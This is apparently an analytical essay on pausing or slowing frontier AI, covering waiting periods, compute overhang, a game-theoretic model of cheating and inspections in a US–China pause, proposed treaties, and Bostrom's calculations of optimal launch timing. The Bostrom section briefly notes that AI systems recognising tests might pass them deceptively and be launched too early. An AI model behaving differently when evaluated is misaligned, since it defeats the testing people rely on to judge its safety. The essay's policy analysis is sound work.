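| Waiting period | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
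|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with a lot of uncertainty. The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

A two-week waiting period delays progress more than a six-week pause in pretraining because the waiting period applies repeatedly. It also continues into the stage when AI does most of the research and each new model speeds up the work considerably, so the second milestone is delayed about twice as long as the first.

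A waiting period still has a limited effect because the company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

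Lifland still welcomes the 14-day rule, partly because it gives Anthropic practice at pacing. A longer wait would delay progress more, and in August the AI Futures Project suggested a wait of nine months. But if its estimates are roughly right, a year's delay would require something closer to Larsen and Dean's cap.

### Compute overhang

If chips keep arriving during a pause, the company restarts with more computing power than it had when it stopped. This extra capacity is called a compute overhang. Better algorithms can build up in the same way. annawang would let companies keep training during a waiting period, because delaying training would leave them with a stock of untested improvements to use all at once.

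In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples during a 12-month pause. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a company that pauses at the start begins its research twice as fast as it would have without the pause. Gan's formulas then put the end of the takeoff period at about month 23 instead of month 18, so a year's pause delays the final system by only about 5 months. The company also crosses the upper half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

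The usual worry is that this makes the most dangerous stage even faster, leaving researchers less time to study each new model before the next one arrives and governments less time to react. The AI Futures Project worries most about an international agreement that collapses after leaving a lot of computing power unused, which it compares to "dry tinder".

Gan finds that an early pause can lower the risk even with an overhang and if safety researchers learn nothing from the extra time. The pause adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the company's system is still fairly harmless. Afterwards, the company spends less time with each of the more dangerous systems, which removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the system in use is already so dangerous that waiting raises the risk.

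This result depends on Gan's assumption that monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, which means that hurrying an advance doesn't make it more dangerous. If monthly step hazard instead rises with the square of the speed and nothing else in the scenario changes, the same early pause raises the chance of catastrophe to about 78 percent.

Gan's assumption seems doubtful for AI companies. But these changes are only 3 to 5 points either way, and in Gan's scenario what researchers learn during a pause matters much more. An overhang is therefore a weak argument against a pause if companies use it for safety research, and a stronger one if nobody learns anything.

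A government can also limit the overhang by continuing to restrict research after the pause. In Gan's model, a company that puts its research computing power into safety for a year, then goes back to spending its old share of computing power on research, has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is 15 percent if the company instead uses only enough computing power after the pause to advance at its original pace. This suggests that how a pause ends also affects the risk, although the comparison isn't exact because the first pause starts six weeks later than the second.

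### Slowdowns nobody chooses

AI progress could also slow without anyone choosing to slow it. Chip factories or power stations might fail to keep up with demand, investors might lose confidence, or researchers might run out of ideas for better algorithms. IFP, an American think tank, adds that companies could run short of training data, or that gains in subjects like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, might not carry over to messier work. It wants Congress to ensure that there is enough electricity and that companies can build data centres. It also mentions a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would be a political decision but could slow AI without helping safety research.

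There was little sign of such a slowdown in 2026. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed faster improvement with its Mythos models. As of August, independent tests by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent acceleration or slowdown. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. A shortage of chips or power in the late 2020s could therefore begin while companies were still handing their research over to AI.

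Under Gan's formulas, if such a shortage made computing power double every 12 months instead of every six, the takeoff period would last about 22 months instead of 18. If computing power stopped growing, it would last about 32 months. That delay of nearly 14 months is longer than the one Larsen and Dean expect from their cap, though the two estimates come from different models.

Whether a shortage of computing power reduces risk depends on what happens to safety research. Gan's model links the speed of safety research to its share of computing power, so a shortage doesn't slow that research if its share stays the same. On that assumption, completely stopping the growth of computing power would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 63 percent. If safety research also became 15 percent less productive, the benefit would disappear. If it became half as productive, the chance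 of catastrophe would rise to about 95 percent, mostly because so much less safety research would get done.

The effect of a slowdown on safety research would depend on its cause. If researchers stopped finding better algorithms, companies would still have their money, staff and chips, and safety teams could study the same models for longer. If chips or electricity ran short, safety teams would have to compete for them with paying customers and capability research. OpenAI's superalignment team found this hard even while the industry was growing quickly.

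A fall in investment would probably be the worst way to slow progress for safety research. Companies would want to keep the work that earned money soonest, and a lot of safety research doesn't earn any. Outside funders would have trouble replacing the lost money. Slower progress might also make the danger seem less urgent, and people could leave the field. But safety research is cheap enough that a company could protect it if it wanted to, especially if AI agents do more of the work. A legal minimum would help, but if it were a percentage, the amount of safety research could still fall. If a company had half as many chips, 25 percent of them would be 12.5 percent of the original number.

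Moving resources into safety can reduce risk even without a slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period. Its capabilities advance on the original schedule, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. Under the same limit on lost customer service, the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

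A shortage that delays AI by a year could help safety research less than giving safety researchers more chips without delaying AI at all. Even a deliberate slowdown may do little for safety research. IFP's version of pacing would move computing power and staff away from the riskiest automated research, but those resources could go to new commercial uses of AI as well as to safety.

An industry-wide shortage of chips or electricity has one advantage over a delay like Anthropic's. Because the shortage affects every company, a company doesn't fall behind its rivals just by slowing down.

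## Whether a slowdown could be agreed and kept

The time gained from a deliberate slowdown depends on who takes part. One company can slow down while its competitors carry on, one country can slow all its companies while other countries carry on, or the leading countries can slow down together. A slowdown that includes more of the serious competitors can last longer, but it needs more agreement, and each participant has to worry that another is cheating.

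### One company slows

If the leading company is three months ahead of the next one and stops for good, the world gains roughly three months before another company reaches the same level. The world gains almost nothing if the company that stops was already behind.

Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 thinks Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use when it most needs to pause (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026).

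A company that slows down alone also risks losing customers, staff and investors. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Many people outside the companies have money at stake too. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on hopes for AI.

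Companies in the same country could avoid losing ground to one another by slowing down together. Amodei wants companies in democracies to do this, but says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products. A government could remove that legal risk by imposing the same limit on all of them, but they would still have foreign competitors.

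### One country slows

Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from the same six-month lead but allows 12 months for catching up, because in its model the rival learns much of what it knows from the leader.

In Gan's model, the country that is behind (the follower) advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress while the gap is wide. When the leader halts, the gap narrows and the follower has less left to learn from the leader, so it increasingly has to rely on its own slower research.

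A simplified version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows how much difference this makes. Let u be the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower was keeping pace until then,

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If the follower learns nothing from the leader, the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead gives the leader six months. If about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, u is about 3.9 and the ratio is 2, so the same lead gives the leader 12 months.

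Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much Chinese companies would have to learn from American ones for the two figures to be consistent. Gan didn't measure how much they actually learn. If Chinese companies rely less on American research than Gan calculated, an American pause would have to be shorter.

The follower can also cause a catastrophe, so Gan calculates the chance that either country loses control of its AI. This chance is 80 percent if both race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing power to safety. But Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because that country uses its AI to intervene abroad. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower also completes the period, the same pause reduces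 the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

A rule that makes one country's AI safer can increase the danger for the world. In Gan's scenario, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe but raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, which gives a racing follower time to catch up with very dangerous systems of its own. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly. With 25 percent for safety and 5 percent for capability research, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 41 percent.

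A country can pause for longer if it widens its lead. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's methods spread to the follower lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to about 15 months, and the longest safe pause then leaves an 18 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 29 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as limits on chip exports might, adds only about 1.3 months. So a country planning to pause alone has a strong reason to keep its methods secret, even though publishing them would make it easier for outsiders to check its safety work.

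### The leading countries slow together

A joint pause can last longer than 12 months because neither country is catching up with the other. If the danger ends when the first country finishes, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 27 percent after a joint pause of one year, 7 percent after two years and 2.3 percent after three. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 percent after a two-year joint pause.

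Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China paused without worldwide enforcement, the pause would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer elsewhere caught up.

The main problem is cheating. Gan models it as a game in which each country either pauses or advances. The table shows how much one country values each result, in arbitrary units.

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
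|---|---|---|
| **The country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **The country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint pause, worth 2.5 to each, to a race, worth 1.0 to each. But each gets more by advancing whatever the other does, so they end up racing.

Monitoring can change the result. If inspectors discover a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and both are back in the race, at 1.0 each. If they find it too late, the cheat gets 3.2. With a probability p of timely discovery, cheating is worth

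p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

which drops to 2.5 when p is about 32 percent. Cheating doesn't pay above that.

Inspectors have to find the follower's secret programme before it catches up with the paused leader. At the start of the pause, they have 12 months to do this. Gan assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret programme that begins later therefore runs faster, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors have to find it sooner, which makes monitoring more expensive.

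| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

In this example, a country gains 1.5 if all the countries pause instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating but would no longer think it worth the money.

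The date moves a lot when Gan changes the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
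| Follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |

Matching the leader's safety research helps because it makes a joint pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. When monitoring is cheaper, cooperation doesn't break down at month 31.8 of the three-year pause in Gan's example. By then the follower would need longer to catch up than the time left in the pause, so the leader would restart on schedule before being overtaken, and Gan's game would no longer apply.

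### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. Gan assumes that a country values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4, but says no evidence guides either figure. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Gan also chose the cost of monitoring, and assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks too as computing power grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

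The game uses milder chances of catastrophe than the rest of Gan's scenario. When Gan uses the scenario's figures, about 2 percent for a three-year joint pause and 80 percent for a race, the leader at first prefers waiting to restarting a race that dangerous. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

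If full-speed development carries a lower risk of catastrophe, 25 percent, the threat to restart is believable from the beginning, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that cooperation ends almost immediately. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 5.3. Governments that think AI is only moderately dangerous may therefore be unwilling to pay for the inspections that would sustain an agreement.

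Gan may also overstate the temptation to cheat. In the game, a follower wins a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. But even if the leader waited the full three years while the follower cheated from the start, the leader would complete the takeoff period first, at month 39.6. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful in itself.

With a 32 percent chance of discovery, however, a country determined to cheat would usually succeed. By the same formula, holding its chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than either country would pay for in Gan's example. A government that fears a single successful breakout more than Gan's calculation assumes might refuse to sign.

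I trust the mechanism more than any of these dates. A pause that lets countries keep adding chips gives each of them less and less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, also freezing the number of chips would keep the catch-up time constant, though better methods could still shorten it in practice.

### Two plans for a long delay

Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence. The coalition would try to do this before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. People could keep using the models they already had.

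The coalition would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Governments would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are low enough to ban a new run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limits cautiously because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep increasing what developers can get from the same number of operations.

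To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep any group of more than 16 top-end chips in a monitored building. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work half the time, the 16 would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would need only about two weeks to reach 10²², so counting chips would work much better against the largest training runs than against medium-sized ones.

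The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find this research. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a few people working on an idea are much easier to hide than a data centre. Countries that refused to join could face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary.

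Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it straight away. But they said the political will didn't exist, and offered the draft as a long-term goal that governments could approach in stages.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) allows much more progress. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited facilities. Axios' *First look* reports that companies would share everything about their work except the model weights, so outsiders could check it.

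Plan A gives researchers more capable models to study and work with than MIRI's agreement does. It also requires people to live for five years with systems that may already be very dangerous. Five years is much longer than any period in Gan's example, although Gan's numbers don't apply directly to Plan A because the countries in that example pause at a lower level of capability.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote Plan A with five others, doesn't expect policymakers to be eager for it either. He told Axios it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

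### Statements and binding limits

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies agreed. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed another statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe.

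In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. It also warned that one company slowing down alone could make things worse if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress, because companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

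Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, which could make a later slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow development. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between the major companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

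Governments moved more cautiously. After a summit in September, the United States announced that it and China would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without defining them, and that China's account stressed human control. Neither meeting produced a published limit on AI development.

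Also in November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

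The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would be binding if it passed. It would outlaw superintelligence and certain systems that might lead to it, and pause advanced AI development. By early December it had not become law, and Casar was giving priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz's list of the principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

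Company leaders, employees and governments have all said that AI may need to slow down, but none of these letters, talks and declarations obliges anyone to slow down. This is still a large change from 2023, when the leading companies mostly ignored the idea. It would now be harder for them to call a legal limit unthinkable, since several of them have asked for something like one.

### Could governments enforce a slowdown?

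In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was simple, that authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped, and that nobody had a way to enforce an agreement. By September he wanted to slow down and try negotiating with the authoritarian countries, though he still had doubts about how far their compliance could be verified.

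Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A government can monitor the factories and look for large data centres by their electricity use. This is a good answer for now, but they warn that it will weaken as chips spread, more countries learn to make them, and AI speeds up research. Governments that wait for stronger evidence of danger before making an agreement could therefore find it harder to enforce.

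The small number of serious competitors also helps, because two governments can negotiate more easily than twenty. Both would lose everything in a catastrophe. Gan points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arms despite their hostility, and that nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Arms agreements are still rare. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that countries often avoid them because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also expose military secrets. Inspectors in an AI data centre might learn how a rival's best models work. Gan's game includes the financial cost of inspections but not this danger, so real governments may be less willing to accept inspections than the example suggests.

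An interest in survival can support an agreement only if both governments also believe that a race threatens their survival. If one government puts the chance of disaster from a race at 80 percent and the other puts it at 5 percent, the worried government has little to offer except concessions. Clearer evidence of misalignment might make an agreement more likely than better inspection technology would, particularly if both governments could examine the evidence.

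Karpf raises a different objection, that the people asking for a slowdown shouldn't control it. He thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and a limit that held every company at its current position would favor the leader. This is a good reason to keep Amodei from setting the terms, but it isn't a reason against a slowdown. Karpf doesn't use it as one, since he considers the unregulated race a recipe for the worst outcomes and wants public regulation. A government could reduce the leader's advantage by limiting only the most capable systems and letting smaller companies catch up to that level.

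### Should anyone stop alone?

Since no agreement exists, a company that thinks AI is dangerous has to decide what to do in the meantime. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* criticises people who tell such companies to "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness". By his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), these people think worried companies should stop even if they expect others to keep racing, worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and worried countries should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

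Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, but he doubts it will happen and wants to protect a fallback he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets out its steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the companies that take alignment seriously race ahead of those that don't. When their AI is about to become really dangerous, they pause together, concentrate on making one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. The plan is no longer available if the careful companies have already stopped or their most worried employees have left.

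Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. He argues that monitoring and delay are expensive, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes an early pause look wasteful. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.

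Buterin objects that anyone can use the reasoning behind Plan C. American and Chinese companies can each decide that they are the responsible ones and must stay ahead of the other country. If they all act on that reasoning, they all race. He wants people to follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

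Buterin is right that racing makes it harder to persuade a rival to stop. But his rule includes no way for a careful company to protect anyone if its rivals race anyway. A more practical weakness of Plan C is that it relies on a lead that may not exist. If CA23 is right, Anthropic would have only weeks to do the hardest alignment work. Even a year's lead over China would help only if the American companies recognised when to pause and did so together.

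Mowshowitz accepts that a worldwide pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he disagrees about what follows from it. He thinks people who quit and explain why can help bring about a pause, and that advancing capabilities uses up time everyone needs. On balance, he expects reasonable forms of stopping unilaterally to help even Plan C, though he isn't certain.

A company could pause capability research without committing to stop for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that it pause on terms that suit its own organisation, move the research staff to alignment and products, invite other companies to join, and resume if they don't. Anthropic's six-week training delay was similar, but its end date didn't depend on what rivals did.

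To illustrate the risk in Irving's version, suppose a company three months ahead pauses for one month, with a 10 percent chance that this leads to a year-long joint pause. On average, the attempt gains 1.2 months of joint delay. If it fails, the company has lost up to a third of its lead. That looks like a good bet if the lead was too short to be much use anyway, but a worse one if a careful company would need that lead to slow down later.

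Companies could instead promise to pause only if their rivals do. Irving doubts that this would be easier, even though no company would have to go first. Each company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies don't usually act on evidence like that. His own proposal has a similar difficulty when a company decides whether to resume, but by then it has already paused, which gives its rivals something definite to respond to.

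## What delay costs

A slowdown that makes AI safer also postpones any benefits it would bring. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, many people who died during a delay would otherwise have lived much longer.

Bostrom is best known for his work on preventing human extinction, largely for the sake of the enormous number of people who could live in the future. In this paper he considers only people who are already alive. He thinks that for them, building superintelligence is more like having risky heart surgery than playing Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient, but it could also give them many healthy years. Without it, they have a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. Waiting for a better surgeon can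 make sense, but not for too long.

### How long to wait

Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If they launch one and it goes well, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old from then on, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately is better for them than never launching if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

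where p is the chance of catastrophe. This is true for any p below about 97 percent.

They can also wait while safety research lowers p. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when p has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and p* is about 19 percent. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Starting from there, the best wait is

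ln(0.50 ÷ 0.186) ÷ 0.105 ≈ 9.4 years

At that point, another year of research would improve the odds of success by about 2.4 percent, but about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year.

The table gives the best wait in years for other starting risks and rates of safety progress, using the same formula.

| Risk if launched now | Research removes 1% of risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
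|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 |

When research is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extreme. When it is very fast, people don't have to wait long.

Bostrom then adds other preferences. If people care 3 percent less about each further year into the future, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Risk aversion lengthens it again, but not enough to change the general pattern.

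### Fast to AGI, then a pause

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists but before it is widely used, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. Progress slows once they have solved the easy problems.

For example, suppose a newly built AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched at once. Research lowers the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first four months, 25 percent a year for the next twelve, and 5 percent a year after that. The risk falls to 13 percent after four months and 10 percent after sixteen. By the formula above, when research removes 25 percent of the risk a year, it is worth waiting as long as the risk is above about 8 percent. When research removes only 5 percent a year, the risk must be above 32 percent to justify waiting. The pause should therefore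 end after sixteen months.

Safety research is slower before AGI in most of these scenarios, so hurrying through that period gives up little safety and means fewer people die before the launch. Bostrom therefore summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Hurrying toward AGI and then pausing is good advice only if somebody can stop at the right moment. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one where the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Leads are now so short that this pause might last three months instead of sixteen. In that case, hurrying would have brought the danger closer for little benefit.

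In another version of Bostrom's model, researchers decide how long to pause by testing the AGI repeatedly, launching it soon if it passes and waiting longer if it fails. This works better than setting a date in advance, but Bostrom assumes that a system with a 20 percent risk fails a test 20 percent of the time. Systems that recognise tests might fail much less often, and people would then launch them too early.

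### Objections to the calculation

The results depend on superintelligence extending life enormously. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, launching at once would be better than never launching only if the risk were below 33 percent. If the risk started at 50 percent and research cut it by 10 percent a year, the best wait would be about 19 years instead of 9.4. But the best wait is still about nine years whether a cure for ageing gives people 1,400 years or a million.

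The basic model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 percent of the people now alive die each year, but the current rate is about 0.75 percent (62 million deaths a year in a population of roughly 8.3 billion). If the rate stayed that low, the best wait in the same example would be about 20 years. But the rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is somewhere between 9 and 20 years.

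An average also hides large differences between people. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off people would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait.

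In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and counts mainly people's well-being instead of what they want. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it seems likely that many people care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake.

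Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a strong objection to a company or government launching superintelligence based on its own calculation. But it doesn't settle whether people should consent, and a majority that chose to wait would also impose a risk on the sick minority.

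When commenters raised similar objections online, Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend considering only people now alive as the correct view, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments already give much more weight to their present citizens than to future generations. His earlier papers had looked at the question from the other side, and he had planned to do so here too but cut it for length. His answer is a reasonable defence of the paper as an exercise but a weaker defence of "swift to harbor" as advice, because counting future people changes the best delay by decades.

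### If future generations count

For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, the danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. In Binder's model of this case, the best wait is about 38 years if AI risk starts at 50 percent, research again removes 10 percent of that risk a year, and other causes carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction. The 9.4-year example has the same starting risk and the same rate of risk reduction, so the extra 28 years come entirely from the change in whose interests count.

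People alive today could wait nearly 20 years if they gave up a tenth of the life expectancy that the 9.4-year wait would give them. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

*AI pause can be the best course of action*, an online discussion, makes the case for pausing even if the risk is only 5 percent and the delay leads to preventable deaths. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, a five-year pause would lower it from 5 to about 3 percent. For 8.3 billion people, that is equivalent to preventing about 170 million deaths. But about 310 million people would die during those five years. The pause would therefore be better for people now alive only if a superintelligence could have saved fewer than about half of them. That is quite realistic, because new treatments take time to reach everyone. Counting future generations would make the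 case for a pause much stronger.

### A pause that never ends

These calculations assume that people eventually launch. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that after a pause they wouldn't. On this view, AI progress depends on better chips and growing investment, and investment depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter", leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. As evidence, wolajacy cites how badly markets reacted to the recent crisis over Nvidia's chief executive. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

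Politics could also make a pause permanent. Bostrom compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who always wants to get into the cold water a little later. Even if nobody is that inconsistent, the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to wait decades, and their successors can then choose to wait too. Some supporters of a pause would welcome this. Alexander's Plan A in *Against SURA* (2026) includes the option of "fortifying" a global pause so that it can last indefinitely.

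Three weeks before wolajacy's post, Grace (2026) wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding stopping AI too much. She thinks a pause is unlikely to last an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the fear of a permanent stop to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also asks why people today should take the risk from dangerous AI just to prevent people in the future from making the decision.

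The disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is. In the example with a 50 percent starting risk, launching now gives people an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910. If the pause never ended, they would have 40. Waiting is better unless the chance of the pause never ending is more than about 24 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait adds less than a year to life expectancy, so even a 0.1 percent chance of a permanent pause would make waiting worse than launching now.

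Those figures again count only people alive today. For future generations, it also matters that people can reverse a ban, even after a century, but can't reverse extinction. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for people who care about the long term. wolajacy is right that restarting could be slow and expensive, but a long AI winter doesn't mean never building superintelligence.

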